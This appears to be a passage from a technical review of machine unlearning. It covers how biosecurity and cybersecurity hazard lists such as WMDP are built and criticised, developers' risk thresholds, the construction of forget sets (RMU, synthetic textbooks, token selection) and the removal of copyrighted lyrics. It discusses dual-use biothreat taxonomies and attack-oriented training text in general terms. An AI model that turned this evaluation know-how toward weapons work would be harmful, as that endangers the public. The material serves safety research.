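Li and colleagues acknowledge that a public benchmark can't list every area of dual-use biology, and they don't say which areas theirs omits. For release, the last heading in the risk chain, they deliberately included little beyond questions about historical cases, and outsiders can't tell how large these gaps are.

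WMDP also has more ordinary gaps. It has no radiological or nuclear section, although the US executive order that Li and colleagues cite as part of their motivation covered both. Its biology questions focus on agents that could cause a pandemic. The benchmark's questions date from 2024, so they can't reflect threats that have emerged since, a weakness Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why nobody publishes a complete list

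A complete list of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so writing a fuller list is a risky remedy. A team that published everything an attacker needs to know, arranged by step, would have done much of the attacker's research. Songwriters don't face this problem when they publicly name a song they want removed. Li and colleagues warn that even their filtered questions "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

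Secrecy also makes tests harder for outsiders to assess. Ho and Berg (2025) looked at how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Apart from the public benchmarks, they found most of the tests so thinly described that they couldn't tell what was being measured. They accept that some details would be dangerous to share, but they don't think this explains all the omissions. One developer's report, for example, left out the range of possible scores.

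A list of hazardous knowledge to remove improves when other experts criticise it, but secrecy makes this harder. They can't tell what is missing from a list they can't see, and even if it is published, they may not be able to discuss the gaps publicly.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, published only the upper levels of their list, which they judged too general to add to what is already in the literature. They restricted the detailed tasks to vetted users because the full ordered list could serve as a "blueprint" for an attack. Other specialists can therefore criticise the overall structure, but they must be vetted to check the tasks.

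### Organising the list around an attacker's tasks

Ackerman and colleagues built their framework partly in response to benchmarks like WMDP, and they have three complaints about them.

Their main complaint is that a large set of separate questions doesn't show how the answers fit together. They imagine two models taking a test with ten groups of ten questions. One gets 40 right, four from each group. The other gets 50 right by answering everything in five groups and nothing in the rest. The totals make the second model look only slightly more dangerous, although it has five complete bodies of knowledge and the first has none. The same problem affects unlearning, since a model's average score could fall a long way while it kept everything needed for one task.

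Ackerman and colleagues also complain that WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats. A state programme and a small group of extremists would ask a model for very different things. They argue that low-skilled attackers deserve more attention because they are more likely to try and stand to gain more from a model's help. But this focus makes it harder to choose what to remove because, as Ackerman and colleagues admit, an unskilled attacker's questions may be nearly or exactly the same as a harmless beginner's.

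Finally, they point out that much of what an attacker needs to know isn't biology. Their published headings include "Target Selection" and "OPSEC" (operational security) as well as "Production".

The researchers started by drafting a general outline of an attack, and ten biosecurity experts commented on it. This produced nine categories divided into 27 elements. The same experts then identified 117 tasks, all specific to biological weapons and likely to stay relevant for at least five years. Seven experts and eight people without technical training in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on those tasks. The researchers cut these to 1,361 by merging duplicates and discarding questions that were unclear, that applied to terrorism generally, or that anyone could easily answer without an AI model.

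The result is more detailed than WMDP but much narrower, since this first version covers only bacterial threats. It doesn't have much independent support yet, because the ten experts whom Ackerman and colleagues cite as having validated the outline also helped to write it. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework for being organised around tasks and having no explicit scale for how serious a misuse is.

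Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. This limits every list of this kind, because the experts have to reason from past cases and from what they think an attacker would need. A real attacker may have a stronger motive to find a route they missed.

Other groups have based their categories on existing reports, laws and policies. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) adapts its threat categories from the Fink Report, a 2004 US study of biological research that people could misuse. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) derives eight risk categories from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Starting from law and policy makes the choice easier to defend, but *DRYLAB-Bench* kept a task only if good experimental data existed to grade it,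 so a serious hazard without such data would be left out. *BioTIER* (2026) labels each prompt with the level of technical skill its writer presumably has, from low to high, which partly addresses the complaint about different kinds of attacker.

### Facts or practical skill?

Experts disagree most sharply over whether a list of hazardous facts captures the hazard at all. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned through practice. If a lack of this knowledge is what stops most would-be attackers, a model that knows every fact on the list could be of little help to them, and removing those facts could do little to reduce the danger.

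Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say their biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, including how to troubleshoot experiments. They also address the related objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacle. They reply that automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

Ho and Berg think WMDP covers hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion", with many questions that resemble a science quiz. They suggest this is because its makers designed it to help with unlearning, not to measure practical skill.

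They think the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures real risk much better. It asks how to fix problems in complicated virology experiments, often with images, and is designed to use questions whose answers aren't on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By June 2025, AI models had beaten that score. The test covers only virology, but in more depth than WMDP, which covers a much wider area.

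The Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP also define hazardous knowledge differently. WMDP includes published facts because of the hazardous knowledge they connect to, while SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test looks for knowledge that is hard to find. Ackerman and colleagues, who measure a model's danger by how much it adds to existing sources, removed questions that a search engine could answer. A fact from an open-access paper might therefore qualify for WMDP but not for the other two.

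Written tests can't measure every practical skill. Ho and Berg point to physical skills that people learn only through hands-on practice, which would probably take laboratory trials to assess. They suspect that sceptics overstate how much these skills matter, since virology experts treat them as one obstacle among several. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that tacit knowledge is not a reliable barrier. They think better benchmarks could help but may not be enough.

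Since then, evaluators have moved further from testing recall. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents that use tools, and its design principles call for tasks that match individual steps on a path to harm. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI's newest exploratory tests include predicting the results of unpublished experiments and carrying out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

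Practical skill is a difficult target for removal, even if it is the better measure of danger. Skill at troubleshooting is a capability, so there may be no particular texts to collect. Legitimate virologists also want the model to have this skill.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish lists of hazards too, in documents that explain when a new model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these documents and finds that they share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need for them, according to the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

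OpenAI chose risks for its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) follows legal requirements and has different categories. The table also includes Google DeepMind's April 2026 categories, as summarised in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and Anthropic's policy thresholds, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

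| Framework | Hazard categories or thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
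| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research and development |

All four cover biological and chemical weapons, but they differ on much of the rest. Harmful manipulation appears on OpenAI's legal list but not on the list based on its own criteria. Several categories, such as loss of control, concern what a model might do by itself, and it is hard to see which facts anyone could remove to prevent that.

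Even where the developers use the same categories as WMDP, they define the hazard differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers can use these definitions to judge when a model is a concern, but not to choose which text or facts to remove, so a developer who wanted to use unlearning would still need something like WMDP.

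The thresholds also keep changing. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Developers who remove one year's list of hazards from a model might therefore need to treat it again the next year.

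### WMDP in late 2026

WMDP is still in regular use despite these criticisms and its age. *BioVeil MATRIX* chose it for comparison in May 2026 as the most standard reference point among biosafety benchmarks. xAI includes both WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test in the model card for Grok 4.6. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer G42's safety framework lists WMDP's biology questions as a preliminary check and proposes safe laboratory experiments with human participants as a more ambitious test.

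Unlearning researchers depend on the WMDP benchmark more than any other group does. In November 2026 alone, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested new methods on its biology and cybersecurity questions. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used all 3,668 questions, including the chemistry set that Li and colleagues had been reluctant to use for removal.

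Li and colleagues didn't let their unlearning method see the WMDP questions, because they wanted methods that could remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. *Where, What, and How to Forget* instead uses 80% of the questions to find and suppress the knowledge inside the model, and sets aside the other 20% for the final test. Its method therefore directly targets the content of the questions, which were originally stand-ins for knowledge too dangerous to print.

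## How is a list of hazards turned into training text for removal?

The WMDP questions are a test. Unlearning methods train on running text, and Li and colleagues kept the questions out of that training, so they needed separate texts on the same subjects for the forget set.

### Where the WMDP texts came from

For biology, Li and colleagues used the papers the experts had based the questions on, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. RMU therefore trains on the questions' sources but not on the questions themselves. A good result shows that removal generalizes from a paper to questions about it, which is a smaller step than generalizing to hazards the papers don't discuss.

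For cybersecurity, the team ran keyword searches on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The language model Mixtral then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content about attacks, and the team kept passages rated 9 or higher. They told Mixtral not to count textbooks and general resources on the subject unless the passage itself gave clear procedures. As a result, the cybersecurity set consists mostly of practical instructions, while the biology set consists of research papers.

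*SHRED* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, notes that the released forget texts omit some concepts that the WMDP questions test.

Li and colleagues built a retain set for each subject too. The biology set contained papers sampled from across general biology, excluding the forget papers and any that matched keywords from the question topics. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "databases" and "operating systems". But they used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of either set, because RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts. They thought similar texts might teach the model the removed knowledge again.

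The subject-specific sets overlap considerably with the forget sets. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites a single-word overlap of 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity.

### How RMU depends on both sets

RMU adds two losses together:

```
L_forget = average, over the texts in D_forget and their tokens t, of   ‖ M_updated(t) − c·u ‖²
L_retain = average, over the texts in D_retain and their tokens t, of   ‖ M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t) ‖²
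L        = L_forget + α · L_retain
```

A token is a word or part of a word. M_updated(t) is the list of numbers one layer of the model produces at token t during unlearning, and M_frozen(t) is the list an untouched copy produces. The double bars with a 2 stand for squared distance. u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much the retain texts count. For Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the three models Li and colleagues treated, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200.

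The direction u has no connection to biology or computers. An earlier version of the method pushed the model's activity in a direction meant to make it resemble a novice's, but the team found that the effect came from increasing the size of the activity, not from its direction. All the information about the target therefore comes from the two sets of texts.

Suppose the publisher from the previous section uses RMU to remove a detective novel, with the novel as the forget set and WikiText as the retain set. Every token in the novel counts equally, so the forget loss pushes the model's activity towards c·u even on words like "door". The retain loss holds the activity on "door" steady in encyclopaedia articles. The model can lower both losses by responding to anything that distinguishes the two kinds of text, which might be the plot but might also be dialogue or a narrator's tone. Another novel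 looks much more like the forget set than like Wikipedia, so RMU could easily damage the model's knowledge of that novel too.

Something similar happened with WMDP. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by only one point. But accuracy on its virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, although these cover introductory material that the team wanted to keep. Li and colleagues explain that RMU, with WikiText as the retain set, can't precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep.

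### A textbook written by a language model

Collecting texts this way takes decisions that don't transfer to a new subject. Someone who wants to remove another field has to work out again which sources to search and how to filter them. Zhu and colleagues tried to automate the work by having a language model write the forget set, given only the name of a domain such as "biosecurity" or "Harry Potter". They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in three steps:

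1. It names ten subdomains of the domain.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four reader levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), which makes 800 points.
3. For each point, it writes five textbook chapters, which makes 4,000 chapters.

The researchers then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set. They don't say why they selected by length, and a longer sentence doesn't necessarily contain more of the target knowledge.

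The subdomains and reader levels are meant to make the text more varied. To check whether variety helps, the team removed the steps one at a time, and each time the resulting texts repeated each other more. The full procedure clearly beat a single prompt for Harry Potter but made almost no difference for cybersecurity. For biology, it helped with two of the three unlearning methods, but with RMU, text from a single prompt did better on both models tested.

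### Scoring a forget set

Zhu and colleagues compare forget sets with a "utility" score, which rewards forgetting and penalises damage to general ability:

```
U = −0.5 · S_f + 0.5 · S_r
```

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the target, and S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, a trivia test called TriviaQA, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. For Mistral-7B treated with RMU and the experts' biology texts, the calculation is:

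```
S_f = (0.309 − 0.675) / 0.675 = −54.2%
S_r = −5.2%
U   = 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5
```

If the model had dropped to guessing on the biology questions and lost nothing else, it would have scored about 31.5. For cybersecurity the equivalent figure is only about 20, because Mistral knew less to begin with. Scores for different subjects therefore aren't comparable. (For RMU on biology, the MMLU scores printed in the paper don't reproduce the reported changes in general ability, so at least one of those columns probably contains errors.)

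Forget sets with similar scores can also have very different effects. On Llama 3 with Representation Rerouting (RR), one biology forget set scored 22.9 and another scored 21.4. The first lowered accuracy on the target questions almost to the level of guessing but reduced the model's general ability by 16.6%. The second removed less of the target knowledge but reduced general ability by only 4.1%. The formula weights removal and general ability equally, but a company releasing a customer-service chatbot would probably choose a different set from one worried about a serious hazard.

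The score also affects which results are reported. For each forget set, the researchers tried many settings of the unlearning method and averaged the three with the highest utility. This compares the texts fairly, but it uses the WMDP questions to pick the settings. Anyone working on a new subject would need their own test before tuning the method, and writing such a test was a large part of the work on WMDP.

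### Are the synthetic texts as good as the experts'?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their textbooks perform comparably to expert sets. They tested the textbooks on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 with RMU, RR and a third method called ELM. They also tried two cheaper alternatives. For the keyword set, GPT-4o-mini listed 20,000 key facts about the domain. For the filtered set, it picked out relevant documents from existing collections. The table shows each set's utility, averaged over all six combinations of model and method.

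| Forget set | Biology | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert texts (for Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels) | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Filtered documents | 14.5 | 7.4 | not tested |
| Keyword facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | not tested |

For biology, "comparable" overstates the textbook's results, since the experts' texts did better in five of the six combinations. With RMU on Mistral the gap was small, 24.5 against 22.4, but with RMU on Llama 3 it was 28.4 against 15.5. In the Llama 3 case, the textbook did not harm general ability, but the model still answered 49% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 28% when the experts' texts were used.

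The claim is better supported for cybersecurity, although the textbook's average is higher only because of one bad result for the experts' texts. When the researchers used those texts with RR on Mistral, the model's GSM8K score fell from 0.502 to 0.037. Without that combination, the experts' texts would have a slightly higher average.

The filtered documents weren't a fair test of filtering, because the team selected them for the subjects "Biology" and "Computer Science", which are much broader than biosecurity and cybersecurity. Even a perfect filter will produce the wrong forget set if it is given the wrong subject, so some of the low score comes from the choice of subjects.

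A second set of human-collected cybersecurity texts did worst of all. Researchers on an earlier project had scraped these write-ups of hacking contests from the website CTFtime. After RMU with this set, Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of maths problems, fell from 0.502 to 0.045, and Llama 3's fell from 0.753 to 0.018, although maths was not a target for removal. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of how sensitive unlearning is to the forget set. Jha and colleagues similarly concluded, for songs and books, that the chosen data determine both what a method can remove and what else it damages.

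Whether a text is safe to use as a forget set also depends partly on the unlearning method. The WMDP cybersecurity texts that ruined Mistral's arithmetic with RR did little harm with RMU, which left the model's GSM8K score at 0.482.

The Harry Potter results are the most surprising, because the excerpts come from the books themselves. With RMU on Llama 3, the excerpts reduced the GSM8K maths score from 0.753 to 0.206, and the model still answered 37% of the Harry Potter questions correctly. The textbook left the maths score almost unchanged and reduced the Harry Potter score to 26%, close to guessing. Most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, so the excerpts may have marked a lot of it for removal. A textbook about the wizarding world names its characters, places and rules much more often than the novels do.

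Zhu and colleagues present this experiment as removing copyrighted content, but its test asks multiple-choice questions about the stories and doesn't check whether the model can still recite passages. For a publisher concerned about exact wording, a textbook that never quotes the novels could be the wrong forget set, even if it scores well on this test.

### Who decides what the textbook covers?

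In the WMDP project, experts wrote threat models and argued over what to include. In the synthetic procedure, GPT-4o-mini's answer to one instruction determines what is included: "Give me the names of ten subdomains of {domain}." Later steps produce bullet points and chapters only for those ten subdomains, and each gets a tenth of the textbook whether or not it is dangerous.

One of the two published sample passages from the biosecurity textbook explains how different cultures look after their health, and mentions that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian countries. The other recommends that biosecurity programmes work with local communities and indigenous peoples. Both are loosely about biosecurity, but neither would help anyone make a weapon. Two passages are too few to show how much of the textbook is like this, but much of it could well be, because the instruction asks for subdomains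 of biosecurity rather than hazards.

The two cybersecurity samples are about learning from past incidents and sharing threat information. This is defensive knowledge, which Li and colleagues mostly kept out of WMDP. GPT-4o-mini had no instruction to leave it out, so it went into the forget set without anyone having to decide that it should be removed.

The researchers' relevance check can't catch this problem. They showed pairs of passages to two other language models and asked which passage was more relevant to the domain. The models picked the textbook passage in most comparisons. Because the question was about the domain, not danger, they could pick a passage on community consent over one from a technical paper.

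It is surprising, then, that the textbooks work as well as they do. With RMU on Mistral, the biology textbook reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions to 0.309, the same as with the experts' texts. RMU may need only enough text to identify a general area, which would fit other findings that small parts of a forget set can be enough. If so, a low WMDP score is weak evidence that the textbook targeted the right material, because RMU could also have lowered the score by removing the whole surrounding area of knowledge.

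The choice of model to write the textbook also matters. Zhu and colleagues repeated the biology experiment with textbooks by Mistral and Llama 3, using RR. On Mistral, its own textbook scored 29.0, nearly the same as the experts' texts and well above GPT-4o-mini's 21.5. Llama 3's textbook scored 12.7 on both models. Since the method and procedure were the same and the text did badly on both models, the problem is probably Llama 3's text. A user who had only that textbook could not easily have known that the text was at fault.

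Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, argue that the model being treated should always write its own forget set, because an outside model may write about things the treated model doesn't know and miss things it does know. In their system, BiForget, the treated model lists concepts or characters in the domain, then writes passages and questions about each. It also responds to prompts meant to bring out material that ordinary requests miss. The system stops when new passages no longer add much variety. For Harry Potter, BiForget produced a more varied forget set about half the size of earlier ones.

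BiForget addresses the mismatch between two models, but not who sets the boundary. Its stopping rule can detect when the model's output becomes repetitive, but not when a subject is missing from it entirely. It measures relevance by comparing passages with the domain's name, so a vague name still produces a vague forget set.

*RepSelect* (2026) starts from the test instead. It takes 189 WMDP biology questions with short answers and generates three short sentences for each, stating only the fact in question. Using more sentences made unlearning worse, and leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage to other knowledge. This gives tight control over what the forget set contains. The drawback, as with *Where, What, and How to Forget*, is that the target becomes the test questions themselves.

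### Choosing words within a text

Even a well-chosen passage consists mostly of words that nobody wants removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*." If the target is the title of his first novel, only the word "Carrie" needs to be removed. A loss that weights all tokens equally also pushes the model to get worse at predicting "first", "published" and "is".

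Token-level selection gives each token in the forget set a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its forgetting loss by that weight. If "Carrie" has a weight of 1 and everything else has 0, the forgetting loss applies only to "Carrie". Setting the weights without a person labelling every sentence is difficult, and researchers have tried several rules for doing it.

In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) train two small assistant models, one on all the data and the other only on the retain set. The researchers select a token, along with two tokens on either side, if the two models give it very different probabilities, because it then probably depends on the forget set. Simple assistants that only count short word sequences did about as well as ones built on a 7-billion-weight language model.

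Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, either ask ChatGPT to mark the unwanted words or hide each word in turn and have a small model, DistilBERT, predict it. Words it predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by how uncertain the treated model is about it. Many words could follow "the genre of", so the next token gets a high weight, while a predictable "the" gets a low one.

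These rules select words that are surprising or specific to the forget set, which may not be the words someone wants removed. In a sentence about Stephen King, his birthplace may be as hard to guess as the title of his first novel. A rule based on surprise would then select both, even if the request covers only the title.

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) counts a token as part of the target if the model can lose it without getting worse at the retain texts. The method learns the token weights during unlearning, alternating between updating them and updating the model. This builds Peleg and colleagues' point about the retain set into the method: if the retain set contains nothing about horror fiction, general knowledge of horror fiction may count as something to forget.

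Yüce and colleagues also checked how well each rule finds the right words, using labelled answers from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They measured the chance that a rule ranks a target token above an ordinary one, so a random ranking scores 50%. Rules that compare two models, like Wan and colleagues' rule, scored 54–63%. Uncertainty and a simple preference for nouns both scored about 67–68%, and Yüce and colleagues' own method scored 75%. Even the best rule makes many mistakes, on text where the target is usually a name, date or occupation.

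Finding the right words wasn't enough on its own, either. When Yüce and colleagues gave gradient ascent the correct labels, so that it acted only on the target tokens, it scored 39.5 on their measure, which subtracts the loss on retained knowledge from the amount forgotten. With the same labels, a forgetting loss that levels off once a token has become unlikely scored 86.2. When Zhou and colleagues added ChatGPT's labels to NPO, the treated model still lost 74% of its usefulness, so they also trained it to keep the general words and changed the forgetting loss.

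The gains from selecting tokens can be modest. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, Wan and colleagues started with a model that scored 0.55 on questions about the articles it was meant to keep. Gradient ascent with a keeping loss reduced this score to 0.17 when applied to every token and to 0.20 when applied to the tokens they selected. Both versions removed nearly all the targeted knowledge.

Most of this research concerns text in which a few words carry the information to be removed. Hazardous knowledge may be different, since a laboratory procedure can consist entirely of common words in a particular order. Zhou and colleagues treat the removal of WMDP-style knowledge as a separate line of work. *SHRED*, which also selects tokens, reports that with the WMDP texts, no selection rule can pick out a concept that is in the test but never appears in the forget set.

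## Can a search of the training data find everything behind an unwanted output?

Unlike a biosecurity team, a rights holder who wants a song removed can supply the exact words. The company can then build a forget set by searching the training data for those words and collecting whatever turns up, which is more direct than asking a language model for a textbook.

Jha and colleagues tested this with CleanSlate, their benchmark for forget set curation. It contains 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025, 50 books (mostly from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free texts) and 12,088 questions about what happens in them. They used six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each removal request normally covered 50 works.

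### When does a passage count as extractable?

A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce a lyric on one try and something else on the next. An older test ignored this variation by prompting the model once, always taking the most likely next token, and checking for an exact match. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example where that test misses a passage because of a single token, although ordinary sampling produces the passage 16.2% of the time.

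They calculate the probability of the whole continuation instead, as Jha and colleagues do in the 100-character test described earlier:

```
p = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × ... × P(tk | prompt, t1, ..., tk−1)

extractable if p ≥ 0.001
chance of at least one exact copy in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Here t1 to tk are the tokens of the real continuation. A passage exactly at the threshold appears once in 1,000 tries on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 100 tries, 63% in 1,000 tries, and 95% in nearly 3,000 tries.

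Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) chose this threshold in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* as a cautious standard for scientific evidence of memorisation. They think copyright law may need a different one, since a passage that takes thousands of prompts to produce may pose little practical risk. They used continuations of 50 tokens, so a passage at the threshold needs an average probability of about 87% per token. CleanSlate applies the same threshold to 100 characters of English, or about 25 tokens, which lowers the required average to about 76% and makes its test easier to pass.

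Models give some passages high probabilities without having memorised them. "Drive" by The Weeknd came out after two of the models, yet both give high probabilities to parts of its chorus. The chorus is so repetitive that the prompt already contains nearly the same words as the continuation.

Jha and colleagues test each work at ten-character intervals. They call a work extractable for a given model if at least 5% of its passages are extractable, and they draw the removal requests from such works. Even in those works, only 7–8% of the passages were extractable before unlearning. For songs, these passages tend to be in the chorus, and they differ from model to model. "Removing the song" therefore means removing only a small part of it.

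### How a work spreads through the data

Jha and colleagues define a work's "corpus footprint" as all the text that could support a model's reproduction of that work. They estimate it by searching the training data for runs of words that exactly match the work. For example, a song's coverage at five words is the share of its words that fall within a matching run of at least five words.

The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" have 94.2% coverage at five words and 56.4% at 25 words in a sample of the text used late in the training of OLMo 3, a family of open models. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Besides the lyrics pages, Python file and restaurant review mentioned earlier, these include a programming answer that uses the song as filler text and a website that presents the lines as relationship advice. Lyrics can spread very quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December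 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already covered all of its lyrics, even at 50 words.

Songs can also contain text from older sources. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd has about 20% coverage at seven words in data collected before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If a company is asked to remove the song, putting the poem in the forget set could remove a work that nobody complained about, while leaving it out could preserve part of the song.

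These coverage figures can be too high or too low as a guide to what the model learned from. Almost any English text shares some five-word runs with a large corpus, so a short match isn't evidence of copying. But changing capitals or spacing breaks an exact match, and a translation won't match the original's wording. In the works that Jha and colleagues plotted, the passages with the most matches were often the ones the models could reproduce, but the researchers don't claim that any particular document was responsible.

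### What happened when the search results became the forget set

Jha and colleagues tried two kinds of search. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks pieces of text by the words they share with the song and gives more weight to rare words. Infini-gram finds the longest exact strings that the song shares with the training data. The researchers cut the results into 200-character examples, half prompt and half continuation, and kept at most 128 for each work.

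For comparison, the researchers also built a forget set from the passages they would later test. They intended this as a stress test, not a practical option. A company could build a similar set if a rights holder supplied the full text of a song, but a good score would partly reflect training on the test passages.

The table shows the average results for all six models with SimNPO, a method that makes the continuations in the forget set less likely and makes smaller updates as they become improbable. The first two columns of figures show the reduction in extractable passages, and the last two show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

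| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works | Questions about the works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main training text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Infini-gram, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With all three searches, the models on average lost a slightly larger share of the works nobody had asked to remove than of the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. On OLMo-3-32B, the searches cut requested passages by 43–45% and other passages by 31–36%. It was the only model that consistently lost more of the requested passages than of the others. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B barely changed.

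With the first BM25 set, Llama-3.1-8B had a net loss of about 170 of the 599 extractable passages in the requested works (28.9%). It also lost about 5,700 of the 11,130 in the other works (51.2%), which nobody had asked to remove.

Whether this second loss matters depends on who wants the content removed. A company worried about copyright might be glad if the model also lost the lyrics of thousands of other songs, but it would be less happy if the model could no longer quote a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. CleanSlate counts both as damage.

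Using the test passages directly solved the problem of finding the text, but the removal still wasn't selective. Songs outside the request lost the most, with 99.5% of their extractable passages disappearing, compared with 66.9% for books outside it. This fits Jha and colleagues' suspicion that the supporting text overlaps, since songs share choruses and stock phrases far more than books do. The retain set may also have contributed. It was always the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so it would have done little to preserve lyrics. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

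### How much of this is the search's fault?

These results depend too heavily on the unlearning method to be used to score a search on its own. With the same BM25 sets, UNDIAL removed far more of the requested passages than SimNPO or RMU. RMU's average reduction of 32.8% combines very different results from three models. It reduced the number of extractable passages by 97.0% on Llama and 1.6% on Qwen, but slightly increased it on OLMo-3-7B. RMU also lowered Llama's accuracy on the general tests by an average of 38.5 points, so the apparent success there came from a badly damaged model.

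The effect of unlearning the test passages also depends on the method. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the correct next token has become less likely. With the test passages as its forget set, UNDIAL removed every extractable passage in the requested works and left average accuracy on general tests almost unchanged. SimNPO lowered that accuracy by 5.1 points on the same three models. Both methods still removed about 84% of the extractable passages in other works.

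The forget sets also differed in size. For OLMo-3-32B, the searches produced between 2,737 and 6,381 examples, while there were 67,323 test passages. Since the researchers fixed the number of passes through the data, a larger set also meant more updates to the model. The limit of 128 examples per work allows at most 6,400 for a full request. Searches of the later training text came close to that total for most models, so a higher limit might have helped. But size probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because on Qwen3-8B, SimNPO cut the requested passages by 2.8% with Infini-gram's 5,960 examples and by 100% with the 10,128 test passages.

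The searches were also incomplete. The main text searched was an 11% sample of the OLMo 3 collection from five subject areas, such as entertainment and literature. For the four models from other developers, the researchers searched training data that wasn't the models' own. Only 38 works passed the extractability test for OLMo-3-7B, and a typical request included only one or two books, so the results for books are less reliable than those for songs.

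Even with these limits, the results give reason for caution about choosing targets from a list of documents. Finding a text in the data shows that it resembles the target, but removing it may leave the target in place or remove much else. A company would need to test its forget set using its planned method on the model it plans to change, and then check works that nobody mentioned. The copyright case is also unusually favourable, because the company knows exactly what words to search for and CleanSlate tests only for exact reproduction, not paraphrase, translation or style.

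### Completing a text that was never in the data

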